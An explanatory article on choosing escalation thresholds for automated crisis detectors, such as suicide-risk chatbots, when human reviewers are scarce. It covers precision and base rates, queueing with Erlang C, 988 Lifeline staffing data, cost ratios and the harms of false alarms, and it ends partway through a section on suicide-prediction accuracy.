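# Setting escalation thresholds when human responders are scarce

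## What an escalation threshold decides

An escalation threshold is the cut-off at which an automated system stops handling a case alone and passes it on, or escalates it, to a human who can act on it. Chatbots that screen for signs of suicidal intent use such thresholds, as do patient monitors that page a nurse and sensors that alert a police dispatcher. The person who receives the case, called the responder, may be a reviewer at the company, a counsellor on a crisis line (988 in the United States), a nurse or a police officer. Because machines can monitor many more cases than responders can handle, the threshold determines which people a human will look at and how much of the responders' time goes to people who were never in danger.

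### From a score to an escalation

Most of these systems work in two steps. A model reads each case and gives it a score, which is higher the more the case looks like an emergency. The system then escalates every case whose score reaches the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's automated tools flag a conversation and trained staff then assess it in context.

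A score is not necessarily a probability. Some models produce scores with no upper limit, and even on a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.11 may not mean an 11% chance of an emergency. A system whose threshold looks low can therefore still miss many emergencies. The medical triage chatbot in *CLARITY* (2025) has an emergency threshold of 0.11, which its developers chose to keep false alarms down, and their published accuracy figures imply that the detector caught only about half of the emergencies in its test.

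The rule can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an escalation of a case that was not an emergency. A missed emergency is a real one that the system did not escalate. Raw counts of either say little until one knows how many cases there were, so people who judge these systems mostly use three proportions:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real emergencies.
- Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the system escalates. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
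- Precision is the share of escalations that turn out to be real emergencies. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the number of emergencies the system caught. Sensitivity divides it by the number of emergencies that occurred, and precision divides it by the number of alerts the system sent. A reviewer who opens alerts all day gets a good sense of precision but learns almost nothing about sensitivity, because missed emergencies never reach the queue.

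### A chatbot with four reviewers

A hypothetical support chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them are emergencies, a base rate of 0.1%. For comparison, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, a broader category than emergencies.

The chatbot's detector gives each conversation one score. Scores for ordinary conversations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for emergencies follow a curve of the same width with mean 3.5. Four reviewers are on duty at all hours, and each case takes one of them 15 minutes, so together they can review at most 16 cases an hour, or 384 a day.

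Suppose the company sets the threshold at 2.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score for ordinary conversations. In a normal distribution, 0.62% of scores lie above that point, so about 620 of the 99,900 ordinary conversations trigger an alert. The threshold is also one standard deviation below the mean score for emergencies, so the system catches 84 of the 100 emergencies. Reviewers receive about 704 alerts, of which 84, or 12%, are real emergencies. The table below shows the same calculation for a lower and a higher threshold.

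| Threshold | Alerts a day | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,366 | 93 | 7 | 2,273 | 4% |
| 2.5 | 704 | 84 | 16 | 620 | 12% |
| 3.0 | 204 | 69 | 31 | 135 | 34% |

Only the threshold of 3.0 produces fewer alerts than the reviewers can open.

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, and the false-alarm column is the least reliable part of the table because it depends on the far tail of the ordinary curve, where a small change in shape can push many more conversations over the threshold. If the standard deviation of ordinary scores were 1.1 instead of 1, a threshold of 3.0 would produce about 320 false alarms a day, more than double the figure in the table. It is therefore safer to count real alerts before using a fitted curve to plan staffing.

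### Moving the threshold, or improving the detector

Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 3.0 spares the reviewers more than 2,100 false alarms a day, but the system misses 24 more people in danger. The increase from 2.0 to 2.5 prevents about 180 false alarms for each additional missed emergency, while the increase from 2.5 to 3.0 prevents only 32.

Every threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, because the readings for cases and non-cases overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with a simplified test for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. Healthy eyes in their example have readings from 0 to 40, and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so a cut-off anywhere in that range misclassifies some eyes. A lower cut-off detects more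 diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones.

In their mammography example, radiologists order further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5%, which finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the cut-off to 2% might find 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of every 100 women without cancer. The lower cut-off changes how much evidence the radiologists require before they act, not how well they read the images.

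Statisticians draw the options for a threshold as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method that began with radar. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of ordinary cases that set off an alarm, with one point for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, while a better detector has a curve that bows further towards the corner where sensitivity is complete and there are no false alarms. A common grade for detectors is the area under the curve, which Swets and colleagues explain as the chance that the detector, shown one real case and one ordinary case, ranks the real one higher. A coin toss would score 0.5, and the invented chatbot's detector scores 0.993.

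A detector improves when the overlap shrinks. If the company's engineers could raise the emergency mean from 3.5 to 4.5 without changing the ordinary curve, a threshold of 3.1 would give about 97 false alarms and 8 missed emergencies a day, compared with 135 and 31 for the old detector at 3.0. Moving the threshold alone could not reduce both errors. Real products can also differ in both errors at once. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. A filter that the health company Verily built for this task gave 7 false alarms and 9 misses, while a general-purpose filter from Nvidia gave 220 and 217.

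Engineers often recalibrate a model so that a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance, which makes the output easier to read. But Pollanen (2026) proves in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that rescaling the scores doesn't change the available trade-offs if the cases stay in the same order. Every old threshold has a new counterpart that flags exactly the same cases.

### Why most alarms are false when emergencies are rare

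A detector can rank a real emergency above an ordinary conversation 99.3% of the time and still produce mostly false alerts. At a threshold of 2.5, seven in eight of its alerts are false because ordinary conversations outnumber emergencies 999 to 1. An emergency is about 135 times as likely as an ordinary conversation to set off an alert (84% against 0.62%), but that isn't enough to make up for how much rarer emergencies are.

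The figure of 135 is a likelihood ratio: sensitivity divided by the share of non-emergencies that set off an alarm. Pollanen, whose subject is courtroom tools that predict violent re-arrest, uses a standard formula to connect it to precision:

precision = 1 / (1 + (1 − base rate) / base rate × 1 / likelihood ratio)

For half of all alerts to be real emergencies, the likelihood ratio has to equal the number of ordinary cases per real one. That number is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at the chatbot's base rate of 0.1%. The detector reaches a ratio of 999 only with a threshold of about 3.24. Each day, reviewers would then get about 60 real emergencies and 60 false alarms, and 40 people in danger would get no human attention.

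The formula also shows that a detector's precision depends on how common emergencies are among the conversations it screens. At the same threshold of 2.5, the same detector would have a precision of 58% in a service where one conversation in 100 was an emergency and 94% where it was one in ten. Precision would be 99% in a test set made up half of emergencies, which is a common design. A buyer who relied on that test result would greatly overestimate precision in live use, where it would be 12%.

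Published results also show precision falling as crises become rarer. The Verily filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless messages. Nelson and colleagues project a precision of about 72% if 2% of messages are crises, and the formula gives about 11% if one in 1,000 is. For algorithms that forecast later suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, held the likelihood ratio at 10 and found a precision of 0.1% in low-prevalence populations, 17% in medium ones and 66% in high ones. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), on measuring suicide risk in text, states that the mix of cases in its hand-picked sample cannot show how many alerts a live system would send or how many would be right.

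Researchers have long known about this problem. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide as an example of the limits on predicting any infrequent event. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, a later study that followed 4,800 psychiatric inpatients, tried several statistical methods, all of which missed many suicides and flagged too many other patients for a hospital to act on. Recognising a crisis in a conversation under way is easier than forecasting what a patient will do in the coming months, so today's chatbot detectors can do much better than those early instruments, but a low base rate limits both tasks in the same way.

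Alerts can be useful even when precision is low. A reviewer who picked conversations at random would open about 1,000 to find one emergency, but a reviewer who opened only alerts at a threshold of 2.5 would open about eight. Whether eight is acceptable depends on how much time the seven wasted reviews take and whether anyone is free to do them.

### What the table leaves open

Moving the threshold from 3.0 down to 2.5 would catch 15 more emergencies a day and add about 485 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, which is the harm averted by escalating a real emergency divided by the harm done by one false alarm. The detector's statistics can't supply this ratio. Intuition is a poor guide to the right threshold, even when one error is plainly worse. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000) gives the example of inspecting aircraft wings for cracks. Cracks are so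 rare that a lenient threshold would produce more false alarms than an airline could work with, even though a missed crack can kill everyone on board and a false alarm only grounds a plane.

A threshold that weighs the two errors correctly for a fully staffed team may be wrong for four reviewers. At a threshold of 2.5, the chatbot sends 704 alerts to people who can open only 384, and someone whose emergency alert sits unopened is not much better off than someone whose emergency the system missed. Clinicians who audited conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, had this problem in 2025. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team tightened its threshold for human review because there were more false positives than the clinicians could keep reviewing. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points out that every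 case sent to a busy expert also lengthens the wait for the next one. The harm done by an extra alert therefore depends on how many others are already waiting.

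## Measuring how many escalations people can handle

The chatbot's four reviewers can finish 384 cases a day only if they never pause and a new alert arrives whenever one of them is free. Alerts come in bursts with gaps between them, so a team that received 384 a day would soon have a long queue. Capacity is the number of escalations responders can handle in a given time with an acceptable wait, and it is always below that maximum. To estimate capacity, a company has to count the working time its responders actually have and then calculate how long alerts will wait at different volumes.

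### From a roster to working hours

The maximum number of escalations a team can handle is the number of people at work multiplied by the hours each one covers, divided by the average handling time. Handling time has to include everything that keeps a reviewer from opening the next alert, such as writing notes, consulting a colleague and recovering from a distressing conversation.

Breaks lower the ceiling unless someone covers them. If each reviewer takes an hour off in an eight-hour shift and nobody steps in, an average of 3.5 people are at work and the chatbot's ceiling falls from 384 to 336. The chatbot example assumes full cover, which is expensive. Keeping four people at work around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week. An employee paid for 40 hours might spend 30 of them on cases, after holidays, illness, training and meetings, so the company would need about 23 employees.

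Some of those employees will leave. Responders on the Veterans Crisis Line, a US hotline for veterans and service members, had a turnover rate of 18% in fiscal 2025, according to *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. At that rate, the chatbot company would lose about four reviewers a year. If hiring and training each replacement took three months, about one post would be empty at any given time.

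The same hotline gives an idea of how much slack fast answers require. Callers waited 8.6 seconds on average. The hotline had about 1,150 responders and received about 1.27 million calls, texts and chats in the year, or roughly five per responder per working day, a figure that ignores part-time work.

### Demand on the 988 line

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline has much fuller public figures. More than 200 independent centres answer its calls, texts and chats, and it has used the three-digit number since July 2022. GAO's audit *Suicide Prevention* (July 2026) covers 19.1 million contacts up to September 2025.

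| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in July 2022 | 245,905 | 33,279 | 75,441 |
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Growth | 87% | 260% | 23% |
| Monthly answer rate | rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |
| Monthly average time to answer | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |

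Demand has kept growing since then. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, reports in *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) that total volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier.

Callers' average wait barely changed while call volume nearly doubled, but service was much less steady for texters. When text and chat volume jumped in June and July 2024, answer rates fell and waits grew. Officials attributed the jump mainly to outside advertising campaigns and system improvements. Answer rates fell again from June to September 2025, when more people texted and the average conversation became longer. Officials told GAO that counsellors take longer to become available when conversations are longer.

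Conversation length matters as much as volume. Texts made up 18% of contacts in September 2025, but if counsellors had answered every contact, texts would have taken about 106,000 hours of conversation and calls 107,000. Some counsellors handle more than one text or chat at once, so hours of conversation overstate hours of staff time. But on the Veterans Crisis Line, responders handled only 5% of texts and 7% of chats at the same time as another.

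Vibrant (2020), the nonprofit that administers the 988 network, assumed a handling time of 20 minutes when it estimated what centres would cost to run. The average conversation across all three channels in September 2025 was longer, at about 23 minutes, not counting paperwork.

### Who takes the case next

A call to 988 goes first to a local centre. If nobody there answers within 2 minutes, the system generally reroutes it to a national backup centre, and it does the same with texts and chats after 5 minutes. Officials chose these limits as a compromise, because local counsellors know the nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams, but a person in crisis has nobody to talk to while waiting for a local counsellor.

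Rerouting helps only if the backup centre has staff free. At the national backup centres, the monthly average time to answer a text ranged from 47 seconds to more than 21 minutes, including the time spent waiting for a local centre. According to providers cited by NAMI California (2026), a mental-health advocacy group, more than half of the state's crisis chats and texts went to other states in the previous year because California had too few counsellors. The Spanish-language service has no backup because the backup centres work only in English. After its largest provider of text and chat staff withdrew in July 2025 and another provider cut its hours, the service's chat answer rate fell to about 76%.

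A counsellor may in turn need to send someone to the caller. NRI (2026), a research institute for state mental-health agencies, asked states about their crisis workforce, and 35 of 36 reported a shortage. Eight states described the shortage in their mobile crisis teams as catastrophic, meaning persistent disruption and delay.

The chatbot company therefore has to consider what happens after its reviewers confirm an emergency. At a threshold of 3.0, they would confirm about 69 a day. If the crisis line taking these cases could accept only 40 a day, the other 29 would wait in a second queue that doesn't appear in the company's statistics. The same applies to cases sent to the police, whose time the company doesn't pay for.

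### Staffing and answer rates by state

Answer rates vary widely between states, which national averages don't show. According to 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026), local centres in Texas answered 68% of 30,777 calls, the lowest share among the 50 states. Callers abandoned another 19%, and the remaining 13% went to the backup centres. Mississippi's centres answered 98% of 2,251 calls, in an average of 1.5 seconds. California's centres answered 84% of 55,903 calls.

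*Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Network Open*) reports a survey of the leaders of all 206 Lifeline centres, conducted between May and July 2025. Leaders of 159 centres replied. Of the 144 who answered the question about ideal staffing, 71% said they needed more counsellors. Finding the money to hire was difficult for 89% of centres, recruiting for 81% and keeping staff for 79%.

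These are leaders' own judgements, and two leaders with the same staff and demand might disagree about whether they were short-staffed. The researchers also did not test whether understaffed centres answered more slowly. The more useful finding for measuring capacity may be that 83% of centres also answered other lines, such as local crisis numbers or information services. At those centres, 988 accounted for an average of 45% of contacts, and only 12 of the 132 had counsellors who took nothing but 988 contacts during a shift. Dividing 988 volume by the number of counsellors on duty would make such a centre look far better staffed than it is. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it counted reviewers who also handle spam and billing complaints as fully available for escalations.

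### How the usual measures mislead

Reviewers can be overloaded for part of the day even when the daily average is within their capacity. Suppose the chatbot sends 300 alerts a day, with 17 an hour during six evening hours and 11 an hour the rest of the time, and four reviewers can together finish 16 an hour. The daily average is 12.5 alerts an hour, which is below capacity. In the quiet hours, an alert waits about 5 minutes on average. In the evening, the backlog grows by at least one alert an hour. If emergencies also cluster in the evening, most people in danger will face the long queue.

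Average waits also usually leave out the people who gave up. 988 Lifeline averages only answered contacts, so its 49-second average for Texas excludes 5,840 callers who disconnected before anyone answered. On 988's service for LGBTQ+ young people, the monthly average time to answer a chat never exceeded 55 seconds between September 2022 and July 2025. But GAO found that counsellors answered only about a third of chats in the worst month.

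Measured response times also depend on when timing starts. SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the 988 Lifeline, starts timing only after the caller has chosen a service from the menu, according to its *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*. A chatbot's operator could start timing when someone writes an alarming message or when the alert enters the queue. If the detector runs once an hour, starting at the queue leaves out most of the delay.

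Agencies can also change how they define a measure when results are poor. Georgia requires the company that runs its crisis lines to keep abandoned calls at 3% or less. In 2025 the contractor dropped the firm that managed its staffing, and the share of 988 calls answered within the state fell from more than 80% to 62% in April. Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* describes a letter in which the state's commissioner put the abandonment rate at 18%. The state then narrowed its definition by leaving out calls that disconnected after 30 seconds or less on hold and calls that went to backup centres, and the reported rate fell.

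It can be reasonable to ignore very short calls, because some callers change their minds and some lines drop for technical reasons. But if a state changes the definition after missing a target, the public can't tell how much of the improvement is real unless the state publishes figures under both definitions. Georgia's figures had already differed from the national ones. The state reported answering 89% of its 988 calls in May 2024, while the national administrator reported 84% (Axios, *Mapped*, 2024).

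A company can avoid most of these problems by recording what happened to every alert, including those nobody opened, and by reporting, for each hour of the day, the share of alerts that waited longer than a fixed limit.

### Calculating waits with Erlang C

Call centres commonly estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, which uses the arrival rate, the average handling time *h* and the number of responders *c*. Vibrant (2020) commissioned crisis-centre budget scenarios that used an Erlang model.

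Multiplying the arrival rate by the handling time gives the workload *a*, which is the average number of responders who are busy. Dividing *a* by *c* gives the utilisation *ρ*, the share of the responders' time that cases take up. The chance that a new case has to wait is then:

P(wait) = B / (S + B)

where B = a^c / (c! × (1 − ρ)) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

S adds up the situations in which at least one responder is free, and B those in which all of them are busy. The average wait across all cases, including those that someone opens immediately, is:

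mean wait = P(wait) × h / (c − a)

At 300 alerts a day, the chatbot's reviewers receive 12.5 an hour, and each alert takes 15 minutes to review, so *a* is 3.125 and utilisation is 78%. S is 14.1 and B is 18.2, so the chance that an alert waits is 18.2 / 32.3, or 56%. The mean wait is 0.56 × 15 / 0.875, or about 10 minutes.

| Alerts a day | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
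|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 63% | 32% | 3 minutes | 2% |
| 300 | 78% | 56% | 10 minutes | 10% |
| 360 | 94% | 87% | 52 minutes | 52% |

The first 60 extra alerts add about 7 minutes to the mean wait, and the next 60 add 42 minutes. At 380 alerts a day, still below the ceiling of 384, the mean wait would eventually reach almost six hours.

Waits climb this steeply because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. A reviewer who has nothing to do at 4 p.m. can't use those minutes when six alerts arrive together at 5. The team can clear the resulting backlog only when it isn't handling new alerts. At 300 alerts a day, the reviewers can finish 3.5 more cases an hour than arrive, so they clear a backlog of five in about an hour and a half. At 360, they can finish only one more an hour than arrives, so the same backlog takes five hours, and another burst of alerts usually arrives before they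 finish.

Larger teams respond faster at the same utilisation, because it is less likely that everyone is busy at once. Eight reviewers with 600 alerts a day would be as heavily used as four with 300, but the mean wait would be under 4 minutes instead of 10. A small specialised team, such as one that covers a single language, therefore needs more slack than a large one to keep waits equally short.

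### Why 300 is the planning figure

The chatbot company plans for 300 alerts a day. At that volume, the average wait is shorter than the time it takes to review one alert, and reviewers start on nine in ten alerts within half an hour. Above 300, each additional alert lengthens the wait for the others much more than it would at lower volumes.

Choosing 300 is still a judgement about what wait is acceptable, and a fairly lenient one. At that level, about 42% of alerts would wait more than 5 minutes, the point at which 988 reroutes a text. A company that expects many users to be in immediate danger should plan for 240 or hire more reviewers.

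A load of 300 alerts a day also leaves little margin for error. If reviews took 18 minutes instead of 15, the mean wait would rise from 10 minutes to about an hour, compared with a rise from 3 minutes to 9 at 240 alerts a day. If one reviewer were absent, the other three could finish only 288 cases a day, and the queue would grow until someone filled the seat or the company raised the threshold because of the backlog. At 240 alerts a day, the remaining three could keep up, though the mean wait would be 21 minutes.

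### Where the formula goes wrong

Erlang C rests on several assumptions:

- Cases arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Handling times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- Responders work at the same average speed, take one case at a time and open cases in order of arrival.
- Nobody leaves the queue.

The first assumption is probably the most dangerous for a chatbot. A celebrity's suicide or a faulty software update could set off many alerts at once, making waits much longer than the formula predicts. It is sensible to calculate each hour separately and compare the results with the waits reviewers record. The second assumption can make the formula overestimate waits. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the mean wait would be roughly half what the formula predicts.

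Callers who give up change the result most. A standard extension called Erlang A assumes that each person will wait only a limited time. Suppose the chatbot's alerts were phone calls, 360 a day, and callers would wait half an hour on average before hanging up. The mean wait would be about 4 minutes instead of 52, but around 50 callers a day would never reach anyone. A manager who watched only the waiting time would think the line had enough staff. The wait on a crisis line therefore means little without the abandonment rate, and planners who count only answered calls underestimate how many staff they need.

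Alerts about chatbot conversations stay in the queue, unlike callers who hang up, so the 52-minute figure still applies. But the user may close the app or act on a suicidal thought while the alert is waiting. The reviewer then spends 15 minutes on a conversation that has already ended, and can't reach the user unless the company has another way to contact them. The company could measure its own equivalent of an abandonment rate by logging whether the user was still present when a reviewer opened the alert.

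## Weighing a false alarm against a missed emergency

A company that has compared the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed emergency can calculate its threshold with a little algebra. It could instead set the threshold so that reviewers receive the 300 alerts a day they can handle, but then it wouldn't know whether those alerts do more good than harm, or whether it should hire enough people to open 600.

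### The break-even probability

Suppose a conversation has a probability *p* of being an emergency. If it is one, escalating it brings a benefit *B*. If it isn't, escalating it does harm *C*. On average, escalation gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by *C*, and writing *R* for the cost ratio B / C, gives p × R ≥ 1 − p. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

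escalate when p ≥ 1 / (1 + R)

If *R* is 49, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Among 50 conversations that each have a 2% chance of being an emergency, an average of one will be an emergency, and the benefit of reaching that person equals the harm of 49 false alarms. The radiologists who ordered further tests at a 5% probability of cancer were acting on a ratio of 19.

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often must treat before they are sure of a diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two threshold probabilities of disease for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat immediately above the higher one, and test between them, where the test is worth its risks. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the single-threshold version as above, from the benefit of treating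 a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one.

### From a probability to a score

The chatbot's detector produces scores, so the company has to find the score at which a conversation has a 2% chance of being an emergency. It starts from the odds before anyone reads the conversation, which are 1 to 999, and multiplies them by the number of times likelier that exact score is in an emergency than in an ordinary conversation. For the chatbot's two bell curves, the result at score *s* is:

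odds of an emergency = (1 / 999) × e^(3.5s − 6.125)

At a score of 2.61, the multiplier is about 20.4, which gives odds of 1 to 49, or a probability of 2%. The table shows how the answer changes with *R*.

| Cost ratio *R* | Probability threshold | Score threshold | Alerts a day (rounded) | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.87 | 280 | 74 | 207 | 26% |
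| 49 | 2.0% | 2.61 | 530 | 81 | 450 | 15% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2.21 | 1,450 | 90 | 1,356 | 6% |

Raising *R* tenfold catches 16 more emergencies a day but adds about 1,150 false alarms. Only the ratio of 20 keeps alerts below the 300 the company plans for. The rule assumes a false alarm does the same harm however many alerts are waiting, which is untrue when the four reviewers are busy. Correcting for this requires putting a value on their time, which economists call its shadow price.

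The base rate affects the probability that corresponds to each score, even though it isn't in the formula. If one conversation in 100 were an emergency, a score of 1.95 would already mean a 2% chance of an emergency, and the company should lower its score threshold accordingly.

The 2% applies to the borderline alert. Most alerts score higher, so the average alert has a 15% chance of being real, and reviewers see about 5.5 false alarms for each emergency. Lowering the threshold until they saw 49, the ratio for a borderline alert, would produce more than 4,800 alerts a day, and most of the added alerts would do more harm than good. The gap between 5.5 and 49 therefore doesn't show that there is room for many more alerts.

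### Net benefit and decision curves

To compare thresholds, or whole detectors, the company can put both errors into one number:

net benefit = emergencies caught − false alarms / R

With *R* at 49, a threshold of 2.61 has a net benefit of 81 − 450/49, or about 72 a day, which is equivalent to catching 72 emergencies a day with no false alarms. The net benefit is 47 at a threshold of 2.0, 71 at 2.5 and 66 at 3.0. Escalating nothing gives a net benefit of zero, and escalating every conversation gives about −1,900.

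By these figures, if the true ratio *R* were 49 but the company used the threshold for 20, it would lose the equivalent of about 3 emergencies a day. With the threshold for 200, it would lose about 10. A rough estimate of *R* is therefore much better than none, and the difference between 40 and 60 matters little.

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to compare prediction models when people disagree about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit at every reasonable probability threshold, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous form. A second test finds 40% of those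 cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men.

Suppose a doctor would do a biopsy at a 10% risk, which implies a ratio of 9. For every 100 men, the second test finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 needless biopsies, so its net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3. The net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 10 − 90/9 = 0. But for men worried enough about cancer to accept a biopsy at a 2% risk, the net benefit is 3.8 for the test and 8.2 for a biopsy for everyone, so these men would do better to skip the test and have the biopsy. A decision curve shows where the preferred option changes. People who disagree about the ratio can often still agree on a model, because one curve is highest across the whole range in dispute.

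### Why scores must be calibrated

A threshold of 2% has the intended effect only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 2% of cases scored at 2% are emergencies. Pollanen proved that rescaling the scores leaves the available trade-offs between false alarms and missed emergencies unchanged, but it does change which score corresponds to a true risk of 2%. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every patient's predicted risk by 10. The model would rank patients as well as before, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

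Crisis detectors are especially prone to the opposite error, overstating the chance of an emergency, because developers often add extra emergencies to the training data to give the model enough examples. Suppose the chatbot's engineers trained a model on data in which half the conversations were emergencies and then used its probabilities unchanged. The stated odds would be 999 times too high. A threshold of 2% would flag about 26,000 conversations a day, and a conversation with a true 2% chance of being an emergency would have a stated probability of 95%. Dividing the stated odds by 999 would fix this if nothing else differed between the training data and live use.

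Recent models have the same weakness. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), a study of language-model reasoning about medical records, compared three models for predicting eight diseases. Before recalibration, the models' probabilities had larger average squared errors than simply assigning every patient the base rate. After the researchers recalibrated the models on a separate set of patients, all three had a higher net benefit than sending everyone for review.

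To check calibration, reviewers have to read a random sample of conversations from each band of scores, including bands below the threshold. The samples need to be large when emergencies are rare. Among 1,000 conversations scored near 2%, about 20 should be emergencies, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 29.

### What belongs in each cost

The benefit of escalating a real emergency is the harm that a response would prevent, which is usually much less than the emergency's total harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the risk of death or severe illness is 95% if doctors miss an ovarian cancer and 15% if they find it. Finding the cancer therefore lowers the risk by 80 percentage points, while surgery on a harmless tumour carries a 5% risk of serious complications. The ratio of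 benefit to harm is 80 / 5 = 16, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6%.

Treatments to prevent suicide attempts avert only some of them. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues) draws on trials in which follow-up calls, letters and visits reduced suicide attempts by 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, reduced them by 53%. A planner who counted the full harm of an attempt as the benefit of a follow-up call would overstate *R* about sixfold.

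A false alarm always takes some of a responder's time. Many false alarms also make responders less attentive, an effect known as alarm fatigue. A false alarm can also harm the person flagged, and a small chance of serious harm can outweigh the wasted time.

The chatbot's ratio of 49 could come from these judgements, with harm measured in wasted reviews. The company considers an unanswered emergency as bad as 490 wasted reviews and expects a response to prevent a fifth of that harm, so the benefit of responding is 98. Each false alarm wastes one review. In one false alarm out of 50, the reviewer also sends the police to someone who was safe, which the company considers as bad as 50 wasted reviews. This raises the average harm of a false alarm from 1 to 2, and 98 / 2 is 49.

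With 450 false alarms a day, this company would send the police to nine safe people daily. If reviewers contacted users first and reduced mistaken visits to one in 500, the loss from a false alarm would fall to 1.1 and *R* would rise to 89. The company could then justify a lower threshold. If responses turned out to prevent only a tenth of the harm, *R* would fall to 24.5 and the threshold should rise to about 4%.

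### Evidence on harm to the person flagged

The best measurements come from forced hospital care. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied 16,630 first evaluations for involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2014 and 2023. There, a relative, doctor or police officer reports that someone is dangerous, and an emergency doctor decides whether to hold the person for up to five days.

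The researchers used the fact that patients see whichever doctor is free next, and that some doctors are much stricter than others. Directly comparing the people doctors held with those they released would be misleading, because doctors try to hold those at greater risk. According to the same researchers' summary, *A Danger to Self and Others* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), doctors near the lenient end hospitalise 64% of the people they evaluate, and doctors near the strict end 93%. About 43% of patients were judgement calls, whom some doctors would hold and others would release.

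For these patients, hospitalisation raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It raised the chance of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Hospitalised patients also earned less afterwards, and more of them used homeless shelters for the first time, so the researchers suspect that losing work and housing caused some of the harm.

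Even rare hospitalisations would matter if the estimate carried over to the chatbot. If one mistaken police visit in ten ended in forced hospital care, the company's 164,000 false alarms a year would lead to about 330 hospitalisations and about three additional deaths. But the estimate might not carry over, because the findings are preliminary, come from one county with an unusually high rate of hospitalisation, and cover people already reported as dangerous. They also don't apply to patients whom every doctor would hold, some of whom may be alive because they were held.

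The same study can't isolate the effect of a police visit, because police normally brought in both the people doctors held and those they released. Comparing the two groups therefore leaves out any harm from the journey. Evidence that people later avoid seeking help is weaker. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards, but those patients may have been sicker to begin with. They also cite a UN human-rights expert who wrote in 2017 that involuntary treatment had made many people afraid to seek help.

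A chatbot user who learns that a stranger has read a private conversation might also say nothing the next time. The detector would then have nothing to score, and the company would record neither an alert nor a miss. A company that leaves privacy and later silence out of the calculation because it can't measure them gives them zero weight, which is almost certainly too low.

### How accurate suicide prediction has to be

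In 2021 Ross and colleagues asked how good a suicide-risk model must be before a health system should pay for it. They simulated a population of US primary-care patients, divided into 1,000 levels of true risk. A hypothetical model flagged some patients, who then received an assessment and either safety planning with follow-up calls, at $96 a year, or cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088. The researchers called a programme cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health).

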